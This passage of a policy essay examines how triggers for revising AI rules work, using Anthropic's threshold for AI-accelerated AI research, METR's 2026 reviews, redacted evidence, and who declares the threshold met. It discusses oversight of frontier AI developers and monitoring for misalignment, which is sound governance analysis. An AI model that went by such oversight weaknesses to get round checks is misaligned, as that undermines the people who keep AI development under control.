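Government rules on AI are vaguer. Kolt and colleagues found that four sets of American, Chinese and European rules all allow for revision, but none specifies what information would prompt it. For example, it is unclear what evidence would lead the European Union to add a use of AI to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to foresee every case tend to fail. That is a fair argument for broad wording, but a broadly worded rule can still include an indicator that forces a review.

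### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A revealing test of a company trigger came in November 2026. It involved Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could produce better models that speed it up further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice the pace they would without significant help from AI. For the second, that pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

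In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. It also gave a private version to the evaluator METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

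METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models was low in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also said the public report "understates" the acceleration.

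METR published that review on 5 November, along with a larger assessment based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or three times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI explained about 80% of the increase by October.

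Anthropic said in a share-sale filing on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. The declaration may have appeared first in a filing because companies that mislead investors face legal penalties, which no safety policy imposes.

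### Wording

Because of the word "expect," Anthropic could declare the threshold met without waiting for conclusive data. This is an advantage, because a benchmark trend only shows the results of research already done. But nobody outside the company can check the expectation, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. A government that accepts expectations as grounds for changing course should require a written forecast with numbers and dates, which it can score later.

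The threshold of two was also far more precise than the measurements. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible given that uncertainty, yet it let the company tell the public that it was below the threshold. If the range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% interval, the chance that the true factor exceeds two is roughly 40%. That would trigger a rule requiring a one-in-three chance but not one requiring near-certainty, so the policy should state the required probability.

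The choice of baseline also causes trouble. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. The American benefits trigger had the opposite problem because years of high unemployment had raised its baseline.

Anthropic's threshold depends on what caused the acceleration, which even its own staff couldn't agree on. The ministry's trigger counts claimants whether or not AI caused their layoffs, so an ordinary recession could set it off, but people laid off in a recession would need help too.

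### Indicators that move too late

By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer informative, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test can't register further progress once models score near the top. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who are testers at METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

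Outsiders also see progress late because the strongest models stay inside the company for a while. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Measuring how fast researchers work might give earlier warning. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster they would have to work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old pace, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the required labour speedup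 is now nearer ten times, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

Research takes time to turn into a finished model, so a jump in researchers' speed should come before a jump in benchmark scores. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Such an early indicator could reasonably trigger an outside inspection, which does little harm if the alarm is false. A response that would do more harm in that case should wait for firmer data.

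### Data held by the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing the details could speed up the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. But it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment, by its own account "much more than would be ideal".

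Reviewers had less access before the November assessment. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. The November assessment drew on far more data, and METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

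METR takes no payment for these reviews, but it depends on companies to give it access. A government could give an inspector the legal right to see everything and publish only the verdict, which would protect trade secrets without letting companies refuse access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. The ministry already has the data for its own trigger because it pays the benefits. But it also has a budget to protect, so the statistics office, rather than the minister, declares the trigger met.

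### Who decides, and what happens next

Anthropic wrote the threshold, held the data and decided when it had been met. METR could publish an opinion but couldn't declare the threshold met. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company's declaration four days later rested on different grounds, and no independent body was responsible for deciding whether it had come too late.

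The declaration also led to less action than a response prepared in advance should. Anthropic's policy lists measures for this point, including recording critical development work, using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, security research and regular reports. Yet the company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This reluctance is understandable, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, but it leaves the most demanding response without a trigger until governments or competitors agree to one.

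A company can also rewrite a threshold it is close to reaching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for AI research among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the definitions became more detailed. This is weak evidence of evasion, since Anthropic declared the new threshold met within months. But a company that wanted to evade its own rule could rewrite the threshold too, as Congress did when it raised the benefits threshold at the start of a recession. The ministry's law can make this harder by delaying any change to the trigger for a year and having the statistics office report under both the old and new wording during that year.
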